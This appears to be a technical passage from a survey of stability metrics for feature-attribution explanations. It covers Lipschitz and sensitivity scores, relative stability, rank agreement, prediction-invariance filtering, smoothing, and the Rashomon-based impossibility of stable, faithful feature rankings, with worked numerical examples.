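The oldest scores measure how far the attributions move when the input moves. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of attributions for the input $x$, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz ratio, which is the largest change in attributions per unit of change in the input, among inputs $x'$ within a distance $r$ of $x$:

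$$L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

A lower ratio means greater input stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no threshold for an acceptable ratio, because what is acceptable depends on the application. They use the ratio only to compare methods.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use max-sensitivity, which drops the denominator:

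$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio.

The worked example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, has a kink along the line where the inputs sum to 1, where the neuron switches on. Moving the first input from 0.51 to 0.49 while the second stays at 0.5 crosses the kink.

| | At (0.51, 0.5) | At (0.49, 0.5) | Size of change | Change ÷ input change of 0.02 |
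|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Basic LRP | (0.51, 0.50) | (0, 0) | 0.714 | about 36 |
| Exact Shapley values | (0.005, 0.005) | (0, 0) | 0.007 | about 0.35 |

LRP leaves the threshold out of the inputs' attributions, so it explains an output of 0.01 with attributions of 0.51 and 0.50. Once the neuron is off, LRP has no relevance to distribute, and both attributions drop to zero. The Shapley values split the output of 0.01 equally between the inputs, so they shrink smoothly as the output does.

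The ratio of 36 is for one step, and other steps give higher ratios. The nearest point on the kink is about 0.007 away, and a step to it gives LRP a ratio of 101. Starting closer to the kink, at (0.501, 0.5), raises the ratio to about 1,000, and there is no upper limit. The ratio for the Shapley values never exceeds 1 in this area.

Max-sensitivity avoids this problem. With $r = 0.02$, it is 0.714 for LRP and 0.02 for the Shapley values, and moving the starting point closer to the kink hardly changes either number. Yeh and colleagues prefer it because the Lipschitz ratio can be unbounded in networks with ReLUs.

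Both scores depend heavily on the radius. With $r = 0.005$, no input in the neighbourhood reaches the kink, and LRP and the Shapley values both have a Lipschitz ratio of 1. Evaluators usually estimate the maximum from a sample of nearby inputs, so they can also miss a kink that lies within the radius.

It is debatable whether LRP's jump is a fault. The neuron does switch off, so the model processes the two inputs differently, even though its output barely changes. But a person who sees only the attributions would think something important had changed.

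### Relative changes

Absolute scores depend on the units of the attributions, so a method whose attributions are a hundred times smaller looks a hundred times more stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Index of $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the attributions. This index also depends on the units if change is measured by ordinary distance. It has separate versions for input noise, redundant features, retraining and shifts in the data.

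When only the step across the kink is tested, the index is 0.58 for LRP and 0.99 for the Shapley values. But expressing the model's output in percentage points instead of fractions lowers the index for the Shapley values to 0.59, even though the model and the method are unchanged.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes instead, so that they can compare methods whose attributions have very different sizes. Relative input stability (RIS) divides the relative change in the attributions by the relative change in the input. Relative output stability (ROS) divides it by the change in the output. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues adopted for the OpenXAI benchmark, the formulas are

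$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \,/\, \|\phi(x)\|}{\|x - x'\| \,/\, \|x\|} \qquad \mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \,/\, \|\phi(x)\|}{|f(x) - f(x')| \,/\, |f(x)|}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite their names, both scores measure instability, so lower is better.

Dividing by the change in the input allows for larger changes in the attributions when the input changes more, so small and large alterations can be compared. Dividing by the change in the output avoids penalizing an explanation for the model's own instability. Suppose an input changes by 1%, and both the output and the attributions change by 50%. RIS is 50, a poor score, while ROS is 1 because the attributions changed as much as the output.

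A third score, relative representation stability, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activations. A network can reach the same prediction through different activations, and Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues argue that the explanation should then change as well.

At the kink, both methods get the same relative scores. The LRP attributions and the Shapley values both fall by 100%, so both have an RIS of about 36. The output also falls by 100%, so both have an ROS of 1. In absolute terms, however, LRP's change is about a hundred times larger. A relative score is therefore unhelpful to a reader who would ignore a fall from 0.005 to 0 but not one from 0.51 to 0.

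Relative scores also fail when attributions are close to zero. If the example starts at (0.49, 0.5) and moves the other way, both formulas divide by zero. The original formulas are even more sensitive to small attributions because they compute the percentage change for each feature separately. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as a 900% change, however little the feature matters to the prediction.

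A small denominator also magnifies sampling noise. OpenXAI's results for a logistic regression on German credit records suggest how serious this is. On a logarithmic scale, the average RIS was between 8.9 and 10.0 for three methods that use random sampling, namely SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). It was between −0.8 and 0.5 for three gradient methods that don't use random sampling, and 12.8 for purely random attributions.

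A logistic regression is a smooth model, so the true attributions can't change much between neighbouring inputs. The most likely explanation for high instability scores is that SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad gave slightly different attributions on each run, and the score divided that difference by a tiny change in the input. If so, the test was meant to measure input stability but mostly measured repeatability. An evaluator can check for this by running the method twice on the unaltered input, or by using the same random numbers for the original and altered inputs.

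Max-sensitivity doesn't magnify noise in this way, and SHAP did better on it. Yeh and colleagues tested KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on two sets of small images. KernelSHAP's max-sensitivity was 0.35 on handwritten digits and 0.93 on photographs, compared with 0.47 and 1.08 for integrated gradients.

Even studies that use the same family of scores can disagree about which methods are stable. In their original experiments on neural networks, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable method on the representation and output scores, but in OpenXAI it was among the least stable. OpenXAI's results are for one chosen group of settings, and settings such as the number of samples a method draws affect the results.

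### Comparing rankings

Many people look only at which features come first, so other scores ignore the sizes of the attributions and compare their order. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ features,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap considers only the $k$ highest-ranked features, $T_k$ in one ranking and $T'_k$ in the other:

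$$J_k = \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{|T_k \cup T'_k|}$$

The overlap between two sets of features is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two top-five lists that share four features contain six different features in total, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

With four features, swapping the second- and third-ranked features lowers the rank correlation to 0.8, and so does swapping the third and fourth. The top-two overlap falls to 0.33 after the first swap but stays at 1 after the second.

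Rank correlation and top-k overlap can disagree about which model's explanations are most stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would go by air or by land and sea. They trained each model 100 times, computed a global SHAP ranking of the 47 features for each of the first 20 runs, and compared every pair of those rankings. The linear model had the highest retraining stability by rank correlation, with an average of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two ensembles of decision trees. The tree ensembles ranked first by top-five overlap, with 0.80 and 0.76, while one of the neural networks scored only 0.38.

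Most of the 47 features hardly affect the tree ensembles' predictions, so their attributions are close to zero and their order changes almost at random from one training run to the next. This lowers the rank correlation but not the top-five overlap. The overlap is the more relevant score for someone who reads only the top of the list.

However, retraining the models may not account for all of the disagreement in these numbers. Each repetition also used a new split of the data into training and test sets, explained a new sample of 100 shipments, and drew new random subsets for KernelSHAP.

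Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses it to check whether different test settings rank language models in the same order. For $m$ rankings of $n$ items, where $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks of item $i$ and $\bar{R} = m(n+1)/2$ is the average of these sums,

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

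Suppose three runs rank income, debt and age as (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The rank sums are 4, 6 and 8, their average is 6, and Kendall's $W$ is 96/216, or about 0.44.

$W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Random rankings have an average $W$ of $1/m$, although *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* describes a $W$ of 0 as essentially random. With three runs that average is 0.33, so the 0.44 in the example is weak evidence of agreement. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), the rankings of six kinds of attack across six neural-network designs had a $W$ of 0.921. The study simulated a million sets of random rankings to see how often chance would produce a value that high.

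### Filtering out changed predictions

If a model classifies a photo as a dog but the rotated photo as a fox, the explanation should change, because it explains a different prediction. Comparing the two explanations would reveal more about the model than about the attribution method. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore uses prediction-invariance filtering, which discards every pair of inputs for which the model's top class differs, and reports the share of pairs that remains.

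They list OpenXAI among the frameworks that lack such a filter, although OpenXAI's published formulas for RIS and ROS do require both inputs to have the same predicted class. The filter ignores confidence, so it keeps a pair even if the probability of the top class falls from 90% to 40%. Its effect also depends on the threshold between classes. In the worked example, if an output above 0.5 means "yes", the model predicts "no" on both sides of the kink, so the filter keeps the pair and LRP is penalized for its jump. If any output above zero means "yes", the prediction changes and the filter discards the pair.

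FASS covers four attribution methods, four image-recognition networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS COCO. The methods are integrated gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP and Grad-CAM. FASS does not include LRP. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over random samples. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activations in a late layer of the network, then stretches the resulting coarse heatmap, often just 7 by 7 squares, over the image. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it.

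Without the filter, the prediction changed in up to 99% of the pairs. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* shows that this figure comes from shifting, brightening and compression, which preserved fewer than 1% of predictions in 34 of the 36 combinations of network, dataset and alteration. Rotation preserved 21% to 88% of predictions, and noise preserved 12% to 91%.

The 99% figure is unlikely to be typical of models in use. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks for the datasets. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged tiny images and kept the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and for MS COCO they put a new final layer on each network. The lack of fine-tuning can't explain the equally low figures on ImageNet, which the networks had been trained on. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black borders left by shifting made the images too unfamiliar, but rotation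 also leaves black areas, and it preserved 36–68% of predictions on ImageNet. Filtering is justified whatever the exact figure, because even noise changed the prediction often enough to distort an unfiltered comparison.

The suite scores the remaining pairs in three ways and averages the results. Structural similarity compares local patterns in the two heatmaps, and the other two scores are rank correlation and top-100 Jaccard overlap. These are the averages for ImageNet:

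| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled to 0–1 | Top-100 overlap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. The supplement's more detailed scores don't average to the same values. For Grad-CAM, they average 0.81 instead of 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.64 instead of 0.72 on CIFAR-10. But Grad-CAM also ranks first and LIME last in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and alteration that involve rotation or noise, the two alterations with most of the usable pairs.

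The rank correlations are weaker than they look because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled them so that 0.5 means no correlation. GradientSHAP's 0.570 is therefore an ordinary correlation of 0.14. They describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, but its 0.582 corresponds to 0.16. The overlap scores are similarly low. A score of 0.037 means that the two heatmaps share about 7 of their top 100 values, compared with about 48 for Grad-CAM.

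Grad-CAM's lead is also partly due to its coarse heatmaps. The suite compares heatmaps pixel by pixel without first undoing any rotation or shift. If a dog's ear moves 20 pixels and a precise heatmap moves with it, the heatmap loses points for following the ear. A blurry heatmap loses fewer points because it covers much of the same area before and after. This objection doesn't apply to noise, which leaves everything in place, and Grad-CAM also scored highest there. But a coarse heatmap can still hide changes that a detailed one would show.

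### Separability across repeated runs

For methods that use random sampling, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a score for repeatability. They run a method 50 times on the same model and input, which gives each feature a distribution of attributions instead of a single number. If the distributions of two features hardly overlap, one feature reliably ranks above the other. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, the separability is

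$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(a), q(a)) \, da}{\int \max(p(a), q(a)) \, da}$$

This measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It works like 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, but uses areas under curves instead of counts of features.

An explanation is "$k$-stable" if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated by at least a chosen threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, their averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach 0.9. A lower threshold produces higher values of $k$.

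Conti and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and two other methods, one of which assigned attributions at random, on 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. For a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's in every case on the customer-churn and diabetes data, in 96% of cases on the mobile-phone data and in 74% on the heart-disease data. LIME did better in the remaining 4% and 26%. Results were similar for three other types of model.

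On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP returned virtually the same attributions on every run, which Conti and colleagues explain by the large number of samples. A table with few features has few subsets of features, so a large enough sample can cover nearly all of them and leave almost no noise. SHAP's advantage over LIME may therefore shrink when there are many features or someone uses a smaller sample to save time.

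Separability also depends on the features' true importance. If two features matter equally, their distributions will overlap however carefully the method estimates them. Near the kink in the worked example, the exact Shapley values are 0.005 for both inputs, so their separability is correctly 0. A low $k$ may mean that the method is noisy or that the model has no clear order of importance, and these two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

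### The constant explanation

The main objection to stability scores is that a useless explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a method gives every loan applicant the same attributions: 3 for credit history, 2 for income and 1 for age. Its Lipschitz ratio, max-sensitivity, RIS and ROS are all zero, and its rank correlation, top-$k$ overlap and Kendall's $W$ are all 1. Its scores stay perfect after retraining because the attributions don't depend on the model.

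Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on their sensitivity measure. Conti and colleagues likewise note that arbitrary constants achieve perfect $k$-stability as long as they differ from each other.

Something similar can happen by accident. Sengupta and colleagues report that mutual information and a related statistic scored higher for reliability on their index than SHAP and integrated gradients. These statistics measure how strongly a feature is associated with the output across a whole dataset and don't produce attributions for individual predictions. A number computed from thousands of cases will hardly move when one case changes, so one would expect it to score high on input noise.

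One response is to require a good faithfulness score as well. In the worked example, an explanation that always returns (2, 1) has an infidelity of zero at the point (2, 1) if the test deletes one input at a time. At (0.49, 0.5), the output is zero and deleting either input changes nothing, so this explanation's infidelity rises to 2.5. LRP and the Shapley values both have an infidelity of zero there.

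Another response is the model-randomisation check that Sarpong and Commey describe. The evaluator replaces the model's weights with random values and runs the attribution method again. If the attributions barely change, the method isn't explaining the model. A constant explanation fails this check, and so does guided backpropagation, an established heatmap method. LRP with the epsilon rule has passed. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP.

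This check doesn't fully answer the objection. A lender could compute one global SHAP ranking and give it to every applicant as the explanation of their own decision. The ranking would pass the check, because randomising the model's weights would change it, and its input stability would be perfect, because it is the same for every applicant. Detecting the problem would require a faithfulness test on individual applicants.

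## Whether faithfulness and stability must conflict

An explanation more faithful than the lender's single ranking would have to vary between applicants. Whether greater faithfulness reduces stability depends on how the model behaves between the inputs and on whether the explanation has to fit one model or several.

### Models that change sharply

Suppose a decision tree predicts a 20% chance of repayment for applicants who earn less than $30,000 and a 70% chance for otherwise similar applicants who earn more. Applicants who earn $29,990 and $30,010 are almost identical, but an explanation that gave them almost identical attributions would be wrong for at least one of them. The general argument runs as follows:

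1. A faithful explanation matches the model's behaviour at the input in question.
2. Some models behave very differently at nearly identical inputs.
3. At those inputs, faithful attributions must therefore differ greatly too.
4. Input-stability scores penalise large differences, so they favour an explanation that hides the model's sharp change.

For additive attributions, the third step is arithmetic. If the attributions sum to the output minus a fixed starting point, their changes must sum to the change in the output. With $n$ features, this means that

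$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \ge \frac{|f(x') - f(x)|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the tree uses four features, a jump of 50 percentage points moves the attributions by at least 25 points, however close the two applicants are. So at a jump, no additive method can keep the change in attributions per unit of change in input below a fixed limit. Sengupta and colleagues nevertheless make such a limit the first of their four axioms of reliability. TreeSHAP violates this axiom wherever a tree's output jumps, because its values sum to the output. Their index is less strict than the axiom because it averages over typical small changes, so a jump that few inputs cross hardly affects it. They present the index as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute.

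The argument is weaker for models whose output changes gradually. Moving from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.49, 0.5) across the kink in the worked example lowers the output by only 0.01. The gradient drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0), while the exact Shapley values barely change. Both explanations are faithful, since the gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the input and the Shapley values correctly divide the difference in output from the baseline. How much a faithful explanation has to change therefore depends on which aspect of the model it describes.

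The main objection is that the conclusion applies only to scores that ignore how much the model's output changes. Relative output stability and prediction-invariance filtering both account for this. Where the output is steady, an unstable explanation is a warning sign of unfaithfulness. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much more than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Basic LRP is an example, since its attributions jump at the kink while the output barely changes. At (0.51, 0.5) it gives each input about 0.5, although deleting either one lowers the output by just 0.01.

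*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. Without robustness, several interpretations may fit the same behaviour and lead to different findings. Findings that recur across robust explanations deserve more trust. This is a reasonable way to weed out noise, but robustness doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because methods can share an error and the lender's single ranking is as robust as an explanation can be.

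Another response is to accept a trade-off and state how much weight each property gets. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) proposes optimising explanations directly for a chosen balance of faithfulness, robustness and other properties. In the tree example, suppose the faithful attributions for income are 0 points for one applicant and 50 for the other. Minimising the squared errors plus the squared difference between the two attributions, with equal weight, gives 16.7 and 33.3. An extremely heavy weight on the difference gives about 25 for both applicants, which is wrong for both. Readers can see and criticise the chosen weight, but each applicant's explanation depends partly on the attributions given to neighbouring applicants.

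### Smoothing an explanation

Sometimes an explanation can become more stable and more faithful at once. Smoothing replaces the attributions at an input $x$ with a weighted average of the attributions at nearby inputs $z$:

$$\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z) \, k(x, z) \, dz$$

The weights $k(x, z)$ sum to 1 and are usually larger for closer inputs. SmoothGrad is the best-known example.

The argument for smoothing is that it can improve both faithfulness and stability when explanations are noisier than the model. Suppose that deleting a feature lowers the output by 2 at an input and at all its neighbours, but an explanation attributes 1 to the feature at half of these points and 3 at the others. Every attribution is wrong by 1, but averaging them gives the correct value of 2 and removes the variation between neighbouring points.

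Yeh and colleagues turn this idea into two theorems. The first states that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at $x$ is no higher than the weighted average of the original's max-sensitivity at the nearby inputs. The second concerns infidelity:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{Infidelity}(\phi, z) \, k(x, z) \, dz$$

The constant $C_1$ compares how much the model's response to an alteration differs between neighbouring inputs with how badly the neighbours' attributions predict the response at $x$. $C_1$ is small when the model is much steadier than the explanation. $C_2$ is the share of the squared prediction error that remains after averaging. It is at most 1, and it is near 0 when the errors cancel. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs.

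Smoothing is sure to help only if the fraction in front of the integral is at most 1, which requires $C_2 \le 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, averaging must remove at least 40% of the squared error. The theorem as printed allows $C_1$ to be as high as about 0.71, but the bound is meaningful only when $C_1$ is below 0.25, since the denominator is otherwise zero or negative. Smoothing also does not correct a consistent error. An explanation that attributes 3 to the feature at every neighbour is still wrong by 1 after averaging.

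Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on three methods, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). These are the results for two of the methods, with each feature's attribution multiplied by its distance from the baseline:

| Method and dataset | Max-sensitivity, before → after | Infidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
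| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, MNIST | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Neither score got worse in any row, which is good evidence against a strict trade-off, though the gains in faithfulness were often tiny. The two criteria did conflict in one case from the same experiments. On ImageNet, an explanation designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

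The guarantee in the second theorem has a gap that matters for single decisions. It compares the smoothed explanation at $x$ with the original's average infidelity in the neighbourhood, not with the original's infidelity at $x$ itself. Yeh and colleagues expect these to be close, but near a kink they may not be. In the worked example, averaging the basic LRP attributions at (0.51, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.5) gives about (0.26, 0.25) for both points. Deleting one input at a time then produces these scores:

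| | Infidelity at (0.51, 0.5) | Infidelity at (0.49, 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 0.245 | 0 | 0.123 |
| Smoothed LRP | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.061 |

Smoothing halves the average infidelity and removes the jump. But at (0.49, 0.5), where the neuron is off and basic LRP was exactly right, the smoothed explanation assigns about 0.25 to each input even though the output is zero.

Sarpong and Commey, who restate the result in a 2026 survey, conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the real tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. SmoothGrad in effect explains a blurred version of the model, and adding more noise makes the explanation more stable but less local. In deep networks, where gradients can vary almost like random noise from one input to the next, some blurring may be worth the loss of locality,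 but too much also removes real differences. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites earlier work in which averaging over a region drastically reduced faithfulness.

Changing the model is another way to improve both properties. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to small input changes designed to mislead it, and Yeh and colleagues found that it also made gradient explanations less sensitive and more faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* also describes adversarial training as a way to ease the tension between the two. Changing the model doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

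### Equally good models that disagree

Retraining creates a conflict that smoothing can't remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers rankings of features by global importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP value, and defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first feature more importance.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every retrained model, which is a strict form of retraining stability.
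- A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

The theorem assumes only that, for any two collinear features, training can produce one model that gives the first feature more importance and another that gives the second more. This premise is called the Rashomon property.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that income and the debt-to-income ratio are collinear, and that some ranking has all three properties. Because the ranking is complete, it places one of them higher, say income. Because it is stable, it places income higher for every model. But training can produce a model that gives the debt-to-income ratio more importance, and a faithful ranking for that model must place the ratio higher. So no ranking can have all three properties when the two features are collinear.

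The theorem doesn't need completeness when faithfulness is defined this strictly. Faithfulness to one model requires ranking income above the debt ratio, faithfulness to another requires the reverse, and a single fixed ranking cannot do both. Allowing ties helps only under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful as long as it never contradicts the model's order. The theorem also holds under that definition, but only if the ranking must be complete.

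The proof's premise holds if two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping their roles inside a model then gives an equally accurate model with their importances swapped. A training procedure that treats all features alike will produce the two importance orders equally often, so any fixed order will be wrong for half of the models.

Real features are rarely interchangeable. For a pair whose importances differ by $\Delta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between retrained models, the share of models that reverse the average order is approximately

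$$\text{flip rate} = \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ of 0.5 gives a flip rate of 31%, and a ratio of 2 gives 2%. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate for ratios above 0.5. Below that it predicted an average of 40%, but the observed average was only 18%.

Strong correlation between two features is therefore not enough to make their ranking a coin flip, contrary to the paper's abstract. In loan data from Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important. It is less clear how large the difference must be to keep the order stable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%.

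### What the computer checked

The paper's proofs include 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checks confirm that the central theorem needs no assumption about models other than the Rashomon property. They also exposed two contradictions in an early version of the axioms behind the paper's other results.

Those other results include numerical bounds, which do need further axioms, up to 16 in all. One bound applies to gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Under this bound, the dominant feature of a collinear group has $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times the importance of the others, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This assumes, among other things, that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it.

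At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but the ratio of split counts in simulations was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The Lean proof shows that the bound follows from the axioms, but the simulated trees didn't closely satisfy those axioms. The paper adds a correction factor fitted to the data. According to the paper, its bounds should be treated as orders of magnitude.

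### How common the instability is

To find out how often rankings change in practice, the study trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, varying the random seed. It called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

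This means 68% of the datasets had at least one unreliable pair, not that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so they have more chances to cross the threshold.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every pair with a flip rate just above 10%. But so few models can also make a stable pair look unstable. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with 50 such independent pairs would be classed as unstable 98% of the time. The survey shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't establish 68% as a lower bound.

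A separate experiment with breast-cancer data suggests how much of the instability comes from the models themselves. When each of 50 models had its own split into training and test data, 162 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable. When the data stayed fixed and only the seed varied, 102 pairs were unstable.

### Averaging over many models

The paper's remedy, called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), is to stop insisting on a complete ranking. An analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, calculates each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results. For each pair of features, the analyst then compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

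$$Z = \frac{|\bar{\phi}_j - \bar{\phi}_k|}{s / \sqrt{M}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie. A lender might then say that income and the debt ratio are jointly the main risk factors.

Averaging works because independent variation between models cancels out. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate was 18.7% for single models and 3.7% for averages of 25 models. Resampling the explanations of one model left the rate at 18.8%, because resampling doesn't reduce differences between models.

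The number of models needed for a flip rate of 5% is about $2.71 \, \sigma^2 / \Delta^2$. Twenty-five models are enough if the average difference is at least about a third of its standard deviation. For the hardest breast-cancer pair, the formula gives about 120, and the flip rate with 25 was still 30%. The paper reports that the flip rate fell to zero with 50 models, whereas the flip-rate formula predicts about 14%. However, the experiment had only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was probably the same.

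More seriously, an average over 25 models doesn't describe the one model in use. If that model relies on income and barely uses the debt ratio, reporting a tie hides that difference. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges this by distinguishing what a particular model learned from what models of its kind generally learn. DASH addresses the latter. For debugging a deployed model, the paper recommends reporting the model's own SHAP values next to the DASH ranking, with a warning that they may change after retraining.

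### The limits of the theorem

The theorem does not cover small changes to the input. A model that is never retrained has one global ranking, which can be complete and perfectly faithful to it, and its local attributions may be as stable as the model allows. Retraining also doesn't always produce a different model. When the tree-boosting program used every row and column of the data, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. Training on different subsets of the rows made the rankings unstable again.

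The theorem also concerns only the order of importances. A swap between importances of 0.91 and 0.90 violates stability just as much as a swap between 2 and 0.1, although a reader who sees the numbers would hardly care about the first. But the proof applies beyond SHAP to any method that produces global importances, including averaged LRP attributions, as long as the Rashomon property holds for them. On the breast-cancer data, permutation importance, which measures the effect of shuffling a feature's values, had 396 unstable pairs out of 435, compared with 180 for TreeSHAP.

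The same proof extends to an individual decision if two models rank the features in opposite orders for that applicant. The paper argues that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, but this relies on an independence assumption. Even if the claim is true on average, an applicant with an ordinary income and extreme debts may get the same top reason from every model.

A simulation study trained 25 models on loan data with five income-related features that had a correlation of 0.7. Of the 6,602 applicants denied a loan, 43% had a different top reason depending on which model explained the decision.

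### Stability and sensitivity to the target

For a single trained model, the balance between the criteria depends partly on the attribution method's settings. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) study this balance by comparing a method's explanations of all of a network's outputs for one image. If the network gives scores for "dog" and "fox", the method produces one heatmap for each class. A good method should produce heatmaps that have little noise but still differ between classes. Maeß and colleagues call the second property target sensitivity.

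They first scale each class's attributions to sum to 1 and place them in the columns of a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a list of output scores gives the explanation for that combination of outputs. Singular value decomposition then breaks the matrix into separate patterns, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies that pattern. With the values in descending order, the scores are

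$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \qquad \mathrm{Sensitivity} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \qquad \mathrm{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The stability-sensitivity metric (SSM) is the product of the other two. A large $\sigma_1$ allows large positive and negative attributions that mostly cancel, which appear as noise in a heatmap. "Stability" here is best understood as an absence of noise. It is none of the three kinds defined earlier, because the calculation changes neither the input nor the model and involves no second run.

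Small examples with two classes show what the scores reward:

| Explanation | Attributions for class 1 | Attributions for class 2 | Stability | Sensitivity | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Identical evidence | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
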